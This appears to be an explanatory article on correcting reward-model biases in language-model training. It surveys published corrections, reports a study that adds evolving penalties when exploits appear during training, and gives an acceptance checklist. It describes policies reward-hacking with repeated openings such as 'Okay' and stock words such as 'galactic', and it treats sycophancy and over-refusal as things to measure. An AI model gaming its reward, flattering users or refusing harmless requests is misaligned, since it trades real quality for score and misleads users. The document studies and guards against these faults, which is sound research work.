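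The example also assumes bell-shaped features, a score that is a simple sum, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. These assumptions make the algebra easier, but the general point holds without them. The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, but not how often it does. With a correlation of 0.61 between benchmark accuracy and policy quality, the benchmark is still useful.

The companion proof requires a way to measure true quality and a list of the features that should not change, which is more than most developers have. A clean result covers only the listed features. The definition of success is also strict, because any change in a listed feature counts as a side effect, even one that few users would call a new bias, such as shorter answers naturally containing fewer headings.

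By this strict standard, none of the 30 published works on correcting such biases that the paper surveys reported enough evidence to establish success. For five, the policy got worse in at least one setting, and in two of those cases the new tests with 64 answers showed this. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track a full list of other features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy. Many of these corrections may work well, but none of the 30 works measured the policy's expressed confidence, which a length correction could obviously disturb.

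### Finding new exploits during training

A list written in advance will miss some exploits. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) extend the list while the policy trains in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their reward scores and looks for bad behaviors that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model checks every response against the current penalties, and each one that applies lowers the response's score by half a point. A penalty lapses when the policy stops triggering it.

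The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and short stories, and tracked quality with separate benchmarks:

| | Counselling: best | Counselling: final | Stories: best | Stories: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The policies trained on the reward model alone ended with higher reward scores but lower quality. They developed habits that would be hard to predict, such as beginning about 60% of counselling replies with "Okay" and using the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt.

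The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the new method. Another judge, Kimi-K3, gave the same ranking, with final scores of 4.06 and 3.54. Much of the counselling gain was in a rating for natural, unformulaic replies, which the penalties targeted most directly. The method works only after a habit has appeared, and checking every response adds computation.

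Baldo and colleagues took about 15,000 pairs that showed the habits they had found, added them to the reward model's 30,000 training examples and retrained it. Accuracy on the held-out test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained on the new model still improved and then declined, and most of its exploits were new.

### An acceptance checklist

A developer can run the cheap checks first and stop as soon as one fails:

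1. **Score the held-out slices and benchmarks.** Include pairs in which the longer response is better as well as pairs in which it is worse.
2. **Measure the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt.** A figure pooled over all prompts can improve while this one gets worse.
3. **Compare the spread of the scores before and after the correction.** If the correction halves every score gap, a drift penalty of 0.1 acts like one of 0.2. Adjust the penalty to match, or the two policies won't be comparable.
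4. **Run best-of-N selection** with the old and new reward models on several hundred prompts, and read the answers on which they differ.
5. **Train short policies with both reward models.** Use several random seeds and at least two starting models from different families.

Steps 4 and 5 call for the same measurements on the starting model's answers, the old reward model's results and the new one's:

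| What to measure | How | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens per response for each kind of request, with verbosity grades on a sample | More "too short" grades after a length correction |
| Formatting | Headings, list items and bold phrases per 100 words | A rise when answers get shorter, or plain text where users asked for a list |
| Expressed confidence | A stated probability with each short answer, and a count of hedging phrases in long ones | Confidence rises and accuracy doesn't |
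| Agreement with the user | Objections to right answers and to wrong ones | The policy gives up more right answers, or defends more wrong ones |
| Truthfulness | Short factual questions, and people checking claims in long answers | Any fall larger than the variation between seeds |
| Refusals | Dangerous requests, and harmless ones that sound dangerous | More compliance with the first or more refusals of the second |
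| Repetition | The share of responses with the same opening or an unusual shared word | One habit spreading across unrelated prompts |

People should also compare the old and new policies' answers without knowing which is which. If a language model does this instead, it should not be one that supplied rewards or penalties during training.

The developer should set the limits before seeing the results, for example a fall of no more than two points in factual accuracy. Some results will still be unclear. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, for example, TriviaQA accuracy with the smaller penalty was 52%, four points below the unpenalised runs, with a confidence interval from 47% to 57%. That interval is too wide to justify accepting or rejecting the correction, and running more seeds would help more than adding questions.
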